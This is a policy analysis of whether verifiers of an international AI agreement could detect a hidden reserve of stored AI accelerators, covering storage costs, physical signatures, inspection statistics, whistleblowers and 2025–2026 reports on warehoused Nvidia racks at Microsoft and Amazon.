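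An owner of old chips might not get all of these gains. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better training data, including data that stronger models produce, and a party working in secret would need access to that data. Some gains also appear only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress at 2023 computing levels came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer. In very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law.

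The example reserve is far too large for that limit to apply. Running for 90 days at 40% of its rated speed, it would perform about 10²⁷ operations, roughly 10,000 times the largest scale the study extrapolates to. It could still be too small for future gains that need even larger runs, because the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Better algorithms do little to restore a reserve's lost share, because rivals can use them too. These algorithms matter most for limits on what anyone may build. If an agreement froze chip production but did not restrict research, a hidden reserve would keep its share and become more capable every year.

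### What it costs to wait

For a commercial owner, storing working accelerators is very expensive. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, the $3.7 billion tied up in the example reserve costs $185 million a year. The owner loses more than that because computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so a buyer who waited one year could get the same capacity for about $2.5 billion. The saving varies from year to year, since most of the improvement came when buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

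The lost income is larger still. In *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese report on chips that Amazon could not yet power, 龙 points out that each month a chip spends in a warehouse uses up a month of its five-year economic life and earns nothing. At the October 2026 rental price of $6.01 an hour for Nvidia's B200, the reserve's 72,000 accelerators would bring in about $3.8 billion in a year of constant use, before electricity, buildings and staff. The owner could therefore lose about as much rent in a year of storage as the racks cost. Owners who have no power for their chips lose less, because they could not have rented them out anyway.

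These sums make a long-term reserve look irrational for a business, but they are much weaker evidence about a government, which might consider a few billion dollars a reasonable price for insurance or a breakout.

Stored chips can still be used after the manufacturer ends software support, because the old software keeps working and an owner can store a complete copy with the machines. Without updates, the owner would miss security fixes and would have to adapt new AI programs to the old chips, which takes skilled engineers but no new hardware.

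Missing parts could do more harm. An NVL72 rack contains the links between its own 72 accelerators, but joining 1,000 racks into one system takes switches and cables outside the racks. Without these, the owner would have 1,000 separate machines, which could run many models but would be poorly suited to training a very large one. The owner could strip some racks for spares, and stripping 5% of them would cut the reserve's share only from 1.2% to 1.14%.

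Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's maximum power figures imply that the A100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020, uses about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for the H100 and 475 for the B200. The electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. Running the example reserve for a year would cost roughly $90 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The difference in efficiency matters more where power is scarce, because an owner with a fixed supply could do 2.7 times as much computing with B200s as with A100s.

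### What rental prices suggest

Customers still wanted older chips for most of 2026, judging by rental prices. The B200 index, which covers immediate rentals outside the largest cloud companies, was $6.01 an hour in October, about 40% above its January low of $4.29. 龙 also quotes a Goldman Sachs trader who observed that the H100 and even the A100 still earned good rents, although in theory they should have lost value quickly.

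The H100 is especially informative because Nvidia began shipping it in 2022. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 as the price in actual deals in October and $3.53 as the median advertised price. At $2.74, an H100 rented around the clock would earn about $24,000 a year before costs, close to Nvidia's average selling price of roughly $25,000. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power, so its $6.01 rental price works out to $2.40 per H100-equivalent. The two rental prices come from different indexes, but customers were evidently not paying much less per unit of computing on the older chip.

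The market may now be weakening. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published in The Information on 30 November 2026, described a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, cited brokers on 3 December who said AI startups were quietly trying to offload rented capacity. Parekh (2026) reported in a newsletter post, *AI*, that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11.

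Other figures from the same weeks still showed rising prices. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item, reported that immediate B200 rentals cost 28% more in November than in May. Prices for 12-month contracts had risen 22% and those for 24-month contracts only 14%, which suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 in late November, so measures of the same chip's price can differ widely. Rents can also start to fall while still well above their May level, so the reports don't necessarily conflict.

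All of these prices are for chips that are installed and running. When electricity is the main shortage, high rents partly reflect the value of the power connection, so a crated accelerator is worth less than those rents suggest. A lasting glut of chips would lower the resale value of a stored reserve, but not its computing capacity, and would make the next reserve cheaper to buy.

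## What can be detected from outside a warehouse full of accelerators?

From outside, a warehouse holding the example reserve of 1,000 racks would be very hard to tell apart from other warehouses. If the racks were running, they would need a cooling plant that satellites can see. While they are in storage, lighting the building and drying its air would probably use less electricity than one running rack. Some traces remain, such as lorries, guards and dehumidifiers, but thousands of other buildings have them too. A verifier's best hope, apart from purchase records, is a person who knows what is in the crates.

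### Size and weight

The earlier weight and footprint figures were for bare racks, but a warehouse has to hold the racks in crates, with aisles wide enough for a forklift. The estimate for complete racks assumes that each crate measures 1.2 by 1.5 metres and weighs 1.8 tonnes with its rack inside. It also assumes that the crates are unstacked, that aisles take up as much floor as the crates, and that a lorry carries ten crates.

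An owner might instead keep the accelerators outside racks, in boxed compute trays. Lenovo's tray for the newer GB300 rack holds four accelerators, weighs 29 kg, and is about 77 cm by 44 cm and less than 5 cm high. The reserve would fill 18,000 such trays. The estimate for trays is rougher and assumes 20 boxed trays to a pallet, pallets on shelves three high, the same allowance for aisles, and 26 pallets to a lorry. The owner would still need racks, switches and power supplies to run the trays as designed.

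| | Complete racks in crates | Boxed trays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| Weight with packaging | about 1,800 tonnes | about 600 tonnes |
| Floor area with aisles | about 3,600 m² | about 700 m² |
| Lorry loads | about 100 | about 35 |
| Share of a 20,000 m² warehouse | 18% | 4% |

A distribution warehouse of 20,000 m² is not unusual. If it receives 50 lorries a day (another assumption), the complete racks would equal two days of normal deliveries. Spread over five weeks, they would add about four lorries a working day.

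### The same racks, running and stored

| Means of observation | Running | Stored | Who else has the stored trace? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity supply | about 130 MW, plus cooling | about 54 kW for the building | Hundreds of thousands of US buildings |
| Infrared imagery | Strong, constant heat | Roof warmed mostly by the sun | Nearly every warehouse |
| Cooling plant and water | Large chillers or towers, possibly millions of litres a day | Dehumidifiers, almost no water | Stores of medicines, paper or electronics |
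| Noise | About 92 decibels behind a rack, plus the cooling plant | Fans and forklifts | Nearly every warehouse |
| Radio emissions | Weak | None from the racks | Every building without computers |
| Network traffic | Mostly inside the building | None from the racks | Every building without computers |
| Construction | Substation and cooling plant | Possibly none | Any existing warehouse |
| Optical and radar satellites | Cooling equipment and power lines | Roof, loading docks and lorries | Any distribution warehouse |

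The difference is largest for electricity. Each line that carries power from a local American substation to customers handles roughly 6 MW (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). The running reserve would need more than twenty times that.

If lighting, dehumidifiers and a little heating use an average of 15 watts per square metre over the year, the stored reserve would draw 54 kW across its 3,600 m², or one part in 2,400 of the running load. Even at three times that power, the whole store would use only slightly more than a single running rack.

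A utility can easily measure 54 kW. Parshall reports that Sacramento's utility picked out customers averaging more than 3.8 kW and gave their names to the police. The British Columbia utility BC Hydro found illegal cannabis farms, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kW, by comparing the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded. But 54 kW is unremarkable for a commercial building. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. By Parshall's figures, a warehouse with 72,000 stored accelerators would use about as much electricity as a site running 33 H100s.

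Parshall also looks for loads that hardly change between day and night, since AI training runs around the clock. A dehumidifier's load varies with the weather. Some businesses, including cold stores and telephone exchanges, have flat loads for other reasons.

Infrared cameras can detect the heat of running chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging particularly promising against concealed data centres because that heat is hard to mask. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also says that sites with AI chips are likely to have distinctive thermal signatures. Neither argument applies to chips without power. The store's 54 kW averages 15 watts per square metre of floor, while strong sunshine delivers up to about 1,000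 watts per square metre of roof.

The cooling plant is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre in ordinary satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conclusion relies on a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. When running, the example reserve would use about 13 times that threshold. If cooling towers removed all its heat by evaporation, they would use about 4.6 million litres of water a day. A stored reserve has no cooling plant to find, however many chips it contains.

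A verifier has more time to notice a new data centre than a reserve of crated racks, because crews may spend months building the data centre's substation and cooling equipment. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) likewise find that optical and radar satellites help most with seabed data centres during construction and maintenance, partly because the work needs special ships, and the world has only about 60 cable-laying vessels. A reserve of crated racks needs only an existing building, lorries and a forklift. Radar satellites can detect vehicles through cloud and at night, but their signals cannot penetrate a metal roof.

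Noise, radio emissions and network traffic are weak evidence even when the chips are running. Lenovo estimates about 92 decibels behind a working GB300 rack, but a listener outside would mostly hear the cooling plant. The rack also meets the standard limits on radio interference for commercial equipment, so little of its signal should escape the building. In a training run, the distinctive traffic stays on the network between the machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic to the outside as modest and intermittent. They regard sound and vibration sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, because someone has to place them near a particular site. Near stored chips, the sensors would pick up only the building's fans and vehicles.

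### Why "near-absence" is the right word

A stored reserve still has some signatures. Delivering the complete racks takes about 100 lorry loads. At the price in the earlier example, each load is worth about $37 million, so the owner will probably want escorts on the road and guards at the warehouse. A private owner will probably also want insurance, though a government could do without it. Insurers don't like to cover $3.7 billion of goods at one address without knowing what they are, and they often share a risk that large among several companies.

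Climate control can also be detected. Keeping the air dry may require dehumidifiers on the roof or beside the wall, and regular visits from a maintenance firm. The owner also needs people who know what is in the crates, at least to check on them and plan their eventual use.

Few of these traces point specifically to accelerators. Warehouses for medicines, phones and spirits also have guards and expensive insurance, and archives and paper stores also have dehumidifiers. Deliveries are the least specific trace, because all warehouses move goods in and out. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commercial satellites could identify the movement of computing equipment. That might work if racks travelled uncovered or went to a site already under suspicion, but crated racks look like any other heavy machinery. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview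 about intelligence work, makes the same point about trucks on a bridge, which satellites and algorithms can count but people have to interpret.

Insurance documents and maintenance contracts can be more specific because they may name the goods. But a verifier usually needs a court order, a cooperative company or a spy to read them, so they are closer to records and human sources than to outside observation.

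A reserve could also sit in a storeroom at a declared data centre, where server deliveries are routine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking that data centres have no hidden rooms for undeclared computing equipment. Inspectors would need to extend those checks to ordinary storerooms and nearby buildings the operator uses.

### How many false alarms?

Suppose a country has 10,000 warehouses that could hold the crated racks, and exactly one of them does. An analyst combines all the outside traces into a test that flags 90% of real reserves and only 5% of other warehouses. These numbers are assumptions, and the test is probably better than anything a real analyst could build from guards and dehumidifiers. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged warehouse really holds the reserve:

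P = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Here p is the share of warehouses with a reserve (0.0001), d is the detection rate (0.9) and a is the false-alarm rate (0.05). A flagged warehouse has a 0.18% chance of holding a reserve, or about 1 in 560. If one warehouse in a group of 10,000 holds a reserve, the test flags roughly 500 of the others and has a 10% chance of missing the one with the reserve. For a flagged warehouse to have an even chance of holding a reserve, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

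Combining several tests helps if their errors are independent. A second test of the same quality would then cut the 500 false alarms to 25, and a third would cut them to one or two. But the errors here are not independent, because other expensive goods that damp can damage also need guards, insurance and dry air. A warehouse holding such goods that is mistaken for a chip store on one of these tests will often be mistaken for one on the others.

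An inspectorate could also ignore the traces and inspect warehouses at random. This works well against a violator who has to use many sites. In one of Parshall's cases, a forbidden training run uses about 130 small groups of running chips, hidden among 235,000 possible host sites. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

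Random inspection is much less efficient against a reserve kept in a single building. Inspectors would have to visit 9,500 of 10,000 warehouses to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the reserve were spread over ten warehouses, about 2,600 visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, though that one might hold only a tenth of the chips. Inspectors would also have to look inside crates, which takes longer than checking whether a building has servers running.

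In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect lost or stolen AI chips to be difficult to find, because from a distance the chips resemble other computers and lack "notable physical attributes". The calculations above support this judgement, which did not rely on them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than building a verification system around the search for secret data centres, though they say searching may work for data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips. That exception rests on how conspicuous a large data centre is, so it does not help with the example reserve, whose 72,000 chips are stored in a warehouse.

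Their qualification "from a distance" matters. A person who opens a crate can immediately recognise an NVL72 rack and read its serial number, but it is hard to know which crate to open.

### People who know

Public information reveals more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, so a wider search would find more. Even so, a verifier who suspects a particular owner may not know where to look.

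An insider can tell inspectors which warehouse to search. Even if only one in ten tips about a hidden reserve were correct, a warehouse named in a tip would be over 50 times as likely to hold the reserve as one flagged by the test above. Inspectors who checked every tip could expect to find a reserve after about ten visits.

The best evidence on such insiders is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing, and at least 67% first reported it within a year of discovering it. Secrecy did not prevent reports in intelligence, the most common field, which accounted for 20% of the cases. Most of the wrongdoing was continuous, as keeping a hidden reserve of chips would be.

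Time is on the verifier's side. If n people know about a reserve and each has an independent chance q of reporting it in any year, the chance of at least one report within t years is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

If each of 20 people has a 1% chance per year of making a report, the chance of at least one report within five years is 63%. It rises to 99% with 100 people and falls to 22% with five. Nobody knows the true annual chance per person. If it were 0.1%, the five-year chance with 20 people would be only 10%. Their decisions are also not really independent, since an owner can choose people for their loyalty and they can all fear the same punishment.

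The main limit on using human sources to detect a stored reserve is therefore its small staff. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project and notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 at its peak. A warehouse of crates might need a few dozen guards, drivers and technicians. Most would have no reason to know whether the owner had declared the contents, whereas at least 90% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker examined understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing. The people most likely to know are the officials who ordered the reserve, the accountants who paid for it and the engineers who plan to use it.

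Beri and Baker's sample also makes whistleblowing look more reliable than it is. It includes only successful reports, so we cannot tell from it how often people stayed silent. The cases are famous, 73% are from the United States, and more than half involved organisations with over 10,000 employees. Even in this group, 57–67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation and 13% received death threats. Someone who reported a state's secret reserve in a country without independent courts would face greater danger.

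An agreement can make insiders more likely to report a hidden reserve. Beri and Baker recommend rewards, anonymous reporting and protection, including visas for people who report from abroad. Large rewards have been paid before. Wasil and colleagues describe three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money and shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A treaty body might have no fine from which to pay a reward, but its members could fund one. A payment of 1% of the example reserve's price would be $37 million, which is small compared with the harm of missing the reserve. For people who cannot safely contact a foreign office, Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person rather than wait for them to come forward.

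Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources instead of waiting for volunteers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, partly because cheap technical collection and disinformation will create so much noise. The article is about espionage in general, but its argument fits stored chips well because technical collection can detect so little about them. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about what states can learn without cooperation. They expect unilateral methods to show the broad shape of another state's investment in computing and power infrastructure. This might reveal that the state had bought too many chips for its data centres, but not where the surplus was.

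A tip doesn't prove a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for inspectors to visit suspected sites and check whether chips are there. Once a tip has identified a site, the weak traces become useful, because the verifier has to watch one building instead of 10,000. The racks are also heavy and slow to remove. Moving 1,000 crated racks through five loading docks, at one hour per lorry, would take about 20 hours of continuous work, and a satellite or an observer at the gate could see the lorries leave. A right to inspect undeclared warehouses within a day or so of a credible tip would therefore make human sources much more valuable.

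## Could outsiders count the chips in American warehouses in 2025 and 2026?

Outsiders could not reliably count the accelerators that Microsoft, Amazon and other American companies had bought but not switched on, though journalists and analysts tried between late 2025 and October 2026. They established that some chips were in storage and roughly how fast Amazon was taking delivery of new ones. The best evidence came from an executive's remark and leaked emails, while company accounts and satellite images helped only indirectly.

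These outsiders had no right to enter a warehouse or demand sales records, so their results give some idea of what a verifier could learn if the party it is checking doesn't cooperate.

### Nadella's remark about inventory

On the BG2 podcast in late 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether he agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there would be no surplus of computing power for two or three years. Nadella replied that his biggest problem was power, and that a company that could not finish buildings fast enough might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that it couldn't plug in.

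The sentence was conditional, but Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, a news report on the interview, took it to mean that Microsoft already had such chips. That is the natural reading, because Nadella was describing the company's current difficulties. He had also said in December 2024 that power, not chip supply, was holding Microsoft back, according to Confino's *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (2024).

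Nadella was in a position to know, and few executives like to admit that expensive equipment is sitting unused. However, he gave no number, chip model or location. His remark would give a verifier good reason to ask Microsoft questions, but no way to count the chips.

### Counting Microsoft's chips

In August 2026 the Guardian published an investigation with Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry. Internal documents showed about 2.2 million accelerators installed in Microsoft's data centres. People at the company also told the newspaper that the total had barely changed in a year, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026). Microsoft does not disclose how many GPUs it owns or operates (eWeek, *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*, 2026), so outsiders had no official count to compare with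 the leak.

The figure attracted attention because it looked too low. According to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian trade report on the investigation, Microsoft appeared to have about 10 GW of data-centre capacity, enough for about 6.4 million accelerators if all of it served AI. A more cautious estimate of about 4 million was based on 1.23 GW of AI capacity in 2024 plus the 5 GW that Microsoft said it had built since. Both estimates allow roughly 1.6 kW for each accelerator.

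Neither gap is evidence of chips in warehouses. Both compare installed chips with available power, so a shortfall would mean that Microsoft had powered buildings with too few chips, the opposite of Nadella's complaint. More probably, most of the capacity was never meant for AI. Zitron quotes a September Bloomberg report that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW was for AI chips. He had himself calculated 1.993 GW from the mix of chips in the leaked data, but left that figure out of the August story because he could not tell whether the data covered all of Microsoft's GPUs. If these two nearly identical figures are right, the supposedly missing millions of chips never existed.

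The investigation also compared Microsoft's expected supply of chips with the number installed, which is relevant to storage. Nvidia's public statements implied that Microsoft should have about 1 million Blackwell chips, but the internal documents showed fewer than half that number installed. Subtracting the installed chips from the expected supply gives a crude material balance, with more than 500,000 chips, or about 7,000 racks, unaccounted for.

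Both figures in that balance are uncertain. The purchase figure is inferred from Nvidia's public statements, and a 10% error in it would be 100,000 chips, more than the whole example reserve. The installed total may leave out data centres that Microsoft runs for OpenAI. Some of the remaining chips must also have been in transit or under test.

Microsoft said the newspaper's estimates were inaccurate because of incorrect assumptions, but did not say which ones or give a better number. A company is free to answer a newspaper that way, but an agreement would have to require its members to supply the correct figure and let someone check it.

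The investigation also used satellite images. In April Microsoft said that its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin was coming into operation, but images showed only part of the site working. eWeek reports that the first facility there became fully operational in June. The images helped check Microsoft's claim about the site, but they could not show how many chips were in storage to be installed there.

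### What "construction in progress" contains

Zitron went much further in September 2026, estimating that more than $200 billion of GPUs sat in warehouses. He based this on $374 billion of "construction in progress" on company balance sheets. He also argued that Nvidia's growth came almost entirely from speculative purchases by companies that take years to install what they buy.

Construction in progress is money that a company has spent on assets it has not yet put to use. It can include crated GPUs, but it also includes half-finished buildings, transformers, generators, chillers, builders' wages, and racks that technicians are already testing in a data hall. Companies usually publish one total, so an outsider has to guess how much of it is chips.

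*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200 MW AI training campus at about $8.2 billion, of which about two-thirds is computing equipment and one-third is property and power infrastructure. Two-thirds of $374 billion is about $250 billion, so at first sight Zitron's estimate fits.

An unfinished campus has a different mix from a finished one, however, because the building comes first and the chips come last. The amount under each heading depends on how long the money stays there:

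amount in progress = annual spending × average time before use

Suppose a building takes two years and spending on it is even, so each dollar waits a year on average, and suppose equipment waits three months. If a company spends $1 on buildings and $2 on equipment each year, it will have $1 of building costs and 50 cents of equipment in progress at any moment. Equipment would then make up a third of the total, or about $125 billion of the $374 billion, and that includes network switches and storage drives as well as GPUs.

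To reach $200 billion, equipment would have to wait about seven months, or about five if spending doubles every year, because recent purchases then make up more of the total. Doubling is closer to reality. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that five of the largest buyers spent over $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to spend over $800 billion in 2026. A wait of five to seven months is longer than the three months CoreWeave reported in 2025, but believable for a company that is short of power, and much shorter than the years Zitron describes.

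Epoch AI's sales estimates also suggest that Zitron's total could be about right even if no company was keeping chips for longer than installation normally takes. At $3 million to $4 million a rack, $200 billion buys 50,000 to 67,000 racks, or 9 to 12 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply a backlog of 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If sales then kept growing 2.5-fold a year and installation still took one to two quarters, the backlog would have reached 8 to 14 million worldwide by September 2026. Zitron's figures do not support the claim that most of these chips were in warehouses for the long term.

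Balance sheets can also omit chips. In early October the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted to sell about $8 billion of Grace Blackwell chips to a new company created for the purpose and rent them back. According to 龙, Amazon would own no part of that company. The sale would remove at least 2,000 racks, twice the example reserve, from Amazon's list of owned equipment without moving any of them. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that such arrangements are becoming more common as spending outgrows the companies' cash.

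### Amazon's early racks

In October 2026 Business Insider published details of internal Amazon emails from August. The emails described Early Rack Receipt, a procedure in which Amazon takes ownership of finished racks before they reach a data centre. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*, Amazon expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that. Some American sites lacked the power to run more racks, so Amazon was keeping hardware in "intermediary" warehouses.

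The number of chips a given sum buys depends on the price of a rack. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* assumes a GB200 rack costs $3 million, while Apple reportedly paid up to $4 million for a rack of the newer GB300.

| | About $5 billion (August) | About $3 billion (each later month) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racks at $4 million each | 1,250 | 750 |
| Racks at $3 million each | about 1,670 | 1,000 |
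| Accelerators | 90,000 to 120,000 | 54,000 to 72,000 |

At the lower price, Amazon was taking in the equivalent of the example reserve every month. But these figures describe arrivals, and many of the racks may have gone into a data centre within days. The number in storage depends on two things the emails did not reveal:

racks in storage = racks arriving per month × share sent to a warehouse × average months there

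The leaked figure is consistent with Amazon having anywhere from 75 to 6,000 racks in warehouses. It would have 75 to 100 if a tenth of the racks are stored for a month, and 4,500 to 6,000 if all of them are stored for six months.

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the company regularly keeps finished hardware near its sites and called this "best business practice". One Amazon team had complained in the emails that it had no clear forecast for installing the racks, but the spokesperson disputed that the company as a whole lacked a workable plan, according to a German summary of the report, *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because one team may not know what another has planned.

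The new procedure also changed who owned the waiting chips. 龙 explains that Amazon used to pay only after suppliers had installed the equipment, so the suppliers bore the cost of hardware on its way to a site. Some racks that now count as Amazon's would previously have waited just as long but belonged to a supplier. A verifier who looked only at Amazon would see its holdings jump in August, even if the number of idle racks in the country had not changed. The verifier would therefore need figures from the server makers as well.

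### What satellite images add

The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the shortage. Its *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026) counted 60 GW of data centres under construction. More than 24 GW of that was at 40 campuses, all due in 2027. Most of these campuses were more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. SemiAnalysis expects more than 50 GW of new capacity in 2027, whereas Gerstner, the investor who had interviewed Nadella, guessed about 25 GW.

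If SemiAnalysis is right, most chips now in storage will not stay there long. Even the $200 billion of GPUs in Zitron's estimate would need only about 6.5 to 9 GW, not counting cooling, though newly made chips would compete for the same space. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could become the main shortage in 2027 or 2028. Their forecast is consistent with the claim that many chips were waiting in September 2026, because a building due next year cannot run chips now. SemiAnalysis sells its construction data to investors and Zitron sells a newsletter to sceptics, so both have a commercial interest in their side.

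They also disagree about how much anyone can know. Where's Your Ed At says there is very little reliable information about unfinished data centres, and that press reports call a site operational when only part of it has been turned on. SemiAnalysis addresses this by checking local filings and satellite images. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Jersey site whose developer said in September 2025 that a 50 MW building was nearly ready. An image from mid-December showed workers still installing the second half of the chillers, so SemiAnalysis concluded that only about 25 MW was in use.

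Chillers on a roof show how much computing a building can support. An analyst could use them to estimate the largest number of chips a company can be running, then subtract that from the number it has bought to find how many must be uninstalled. But a small error in a large total can be bigger than a reserve of stored chips. If an analyst misjudged Microsoft's 2 GW of AI capacity by 5%, the error would be 100 MW, enough for about 770 racks. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that their forecast for the largest cloud companies' own North American sites moved by only about 1% in six months, which shows that the forecast is stable but not that it is accurate to 1%.

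### Where each fact came from

| Evidence | Origin | Are chips in storage? | How many? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadella's podcast remark | Executive | Yes, on the natural reading | Unknown | Unknown |
| Count of Microsoft's chips | Leaked documents | Only by comparison with purchases | 2.2 million installed | Microsoft's data centres |
| Construction in progress | Company accounts | Possibly | A sum of money that includes buildings | Unknown |
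| Amazon's emails | Leak | Yes | Value of monthly arrivals | Unnamed warehouses |
| Amazon's reply | Spokesperson | Yes | Unknown | Near its sites |
| SemiAnalysis's construction data | Satellite images and local filings | Unknown | Gigawatts of building capacity | Data centres only |

Everyone who confirmed that chips were in storage worked for the company that owned them. This fits the earlier finding that insiders are the best source on a hidden reserve, but the emails, which came from people who handled the racks, did not include the number of chips in storage. An inspector who receives a leak like this would still need to request warehouse inventories.

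These companies were not hiding chips from inspectors. Nadella raised the subject himself, and Amazon confirmed its practice when a reporter asked. The sales were also on record. OKDiario (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division and Nvidia announced in March 2026 that Amazon would add more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs, starting that year. Reuters reported that Nvidia expected to sell the division a million of them by the end of 2027.

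The leaked emails roughly fit that announcement. If Amazon kept receiving $3 billion of racks a month from August 2026 until the end of 2027, it would take in between 950,000 and 1.3 million accelerators. The comparison is inexact because the announcement also covered Nvidia's next generation of chips and any deliveries before August. Still, anyone who read the news in March knew the approximate scale of the purchases five months before Amazon's staff wrote the emails. The new information in the leak was that some of the racks were going into warehouses. A party that wanted to hide a reserve would presumably announce neither the purchase nor the storage, so a verifier without access to sales records should expect to learn less than these reporters did.

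## How visible does a reserve become when it is switched on?

A sceptic could argue that a verifier doesn't need to find stored chips, because they compute nothing while in storage. Before the example reserve can do any harm, its owner has to supply about 130 MW of electricity, a cooling plant and a network, all of which outsiders are good at spotting. On this view, an agreement should monitor power and data centres and ignore stored chips.

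The best argument against relying on purchase records for verification is that outsiders can see a reserve being brought into use, but this is true only for some owners. If the owner still has to build the data centre, outsiders will probably notice months before training begins. If the owner has a powered hall ready, they get perhaps four to seven weeks' warning, and if the owner replaces older machines with the stored racks, they may get no warning at all.

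### From crate to working cluster

Racks like these leave the factory assembled and tested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*, so most of the work is connecting them. Technicians put each rack in place, connect it to power and the coolant loop, and check for leaks. They then run cables to the switches that link the racks and to the storage that holds the training data. Finally, they load the software and run diagnostics until they have found the faulty parts.

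Much of the equipment needed to run the chips is outside the rack. CoreWeave's account of its first Vera Rubin racks describes valves that control each rack's coolant, a controller for power and leak sensors, liquid-cooled network switches, and storage that keeps data close to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that suppliers' documents on such specialised components could reveal a hidden data centre. But an owner who plans well ahead could store the pumps and switches too.

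| Step | Documented time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get a grid connection of 200 MW or more (US) | over 55 months | Epoch AI |
| Build a site and a system of 100,000 GPUs | 122 days | NVIDIA |
| Double that system | about 92 days | Data Center Frontier |
| First rack on the floor to start of training, same site | 19 days | NVIDIA |
| Bring new GB300 racks into service at an established operator | "a matter of weeks" | CoreWeave |
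| Get one factory-built rack running live work | just over 6 hours | Dell |

The 122 days and the 19 days come from a press release by NVIDIA (2024) about Colossus, the data centre in Memphis that xAI built for its Grok models. At about 1.2 kW per H100, its 100,000 chips would need around 120 MW, so Colossus closely matches the example reserve. The project was also unusually fast, as NVIDIA says such a system normally takes many months to years. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* adds that xAI took over a dormant industrial building, so the 122 days did not include constructing the building shell.

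xAI also did not wait for the grid. Lockwood notes that Colossus drew much of its power from portable gas generators on the site, which attracted complaints about air pollution. Generators can start a reserve quickly, but they are easy to notice.

The United States, at least, has spare electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* lists 23 gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity each, and any one of them could power the whole reserve. The reserve's owner would still have to build a data centre nearby.

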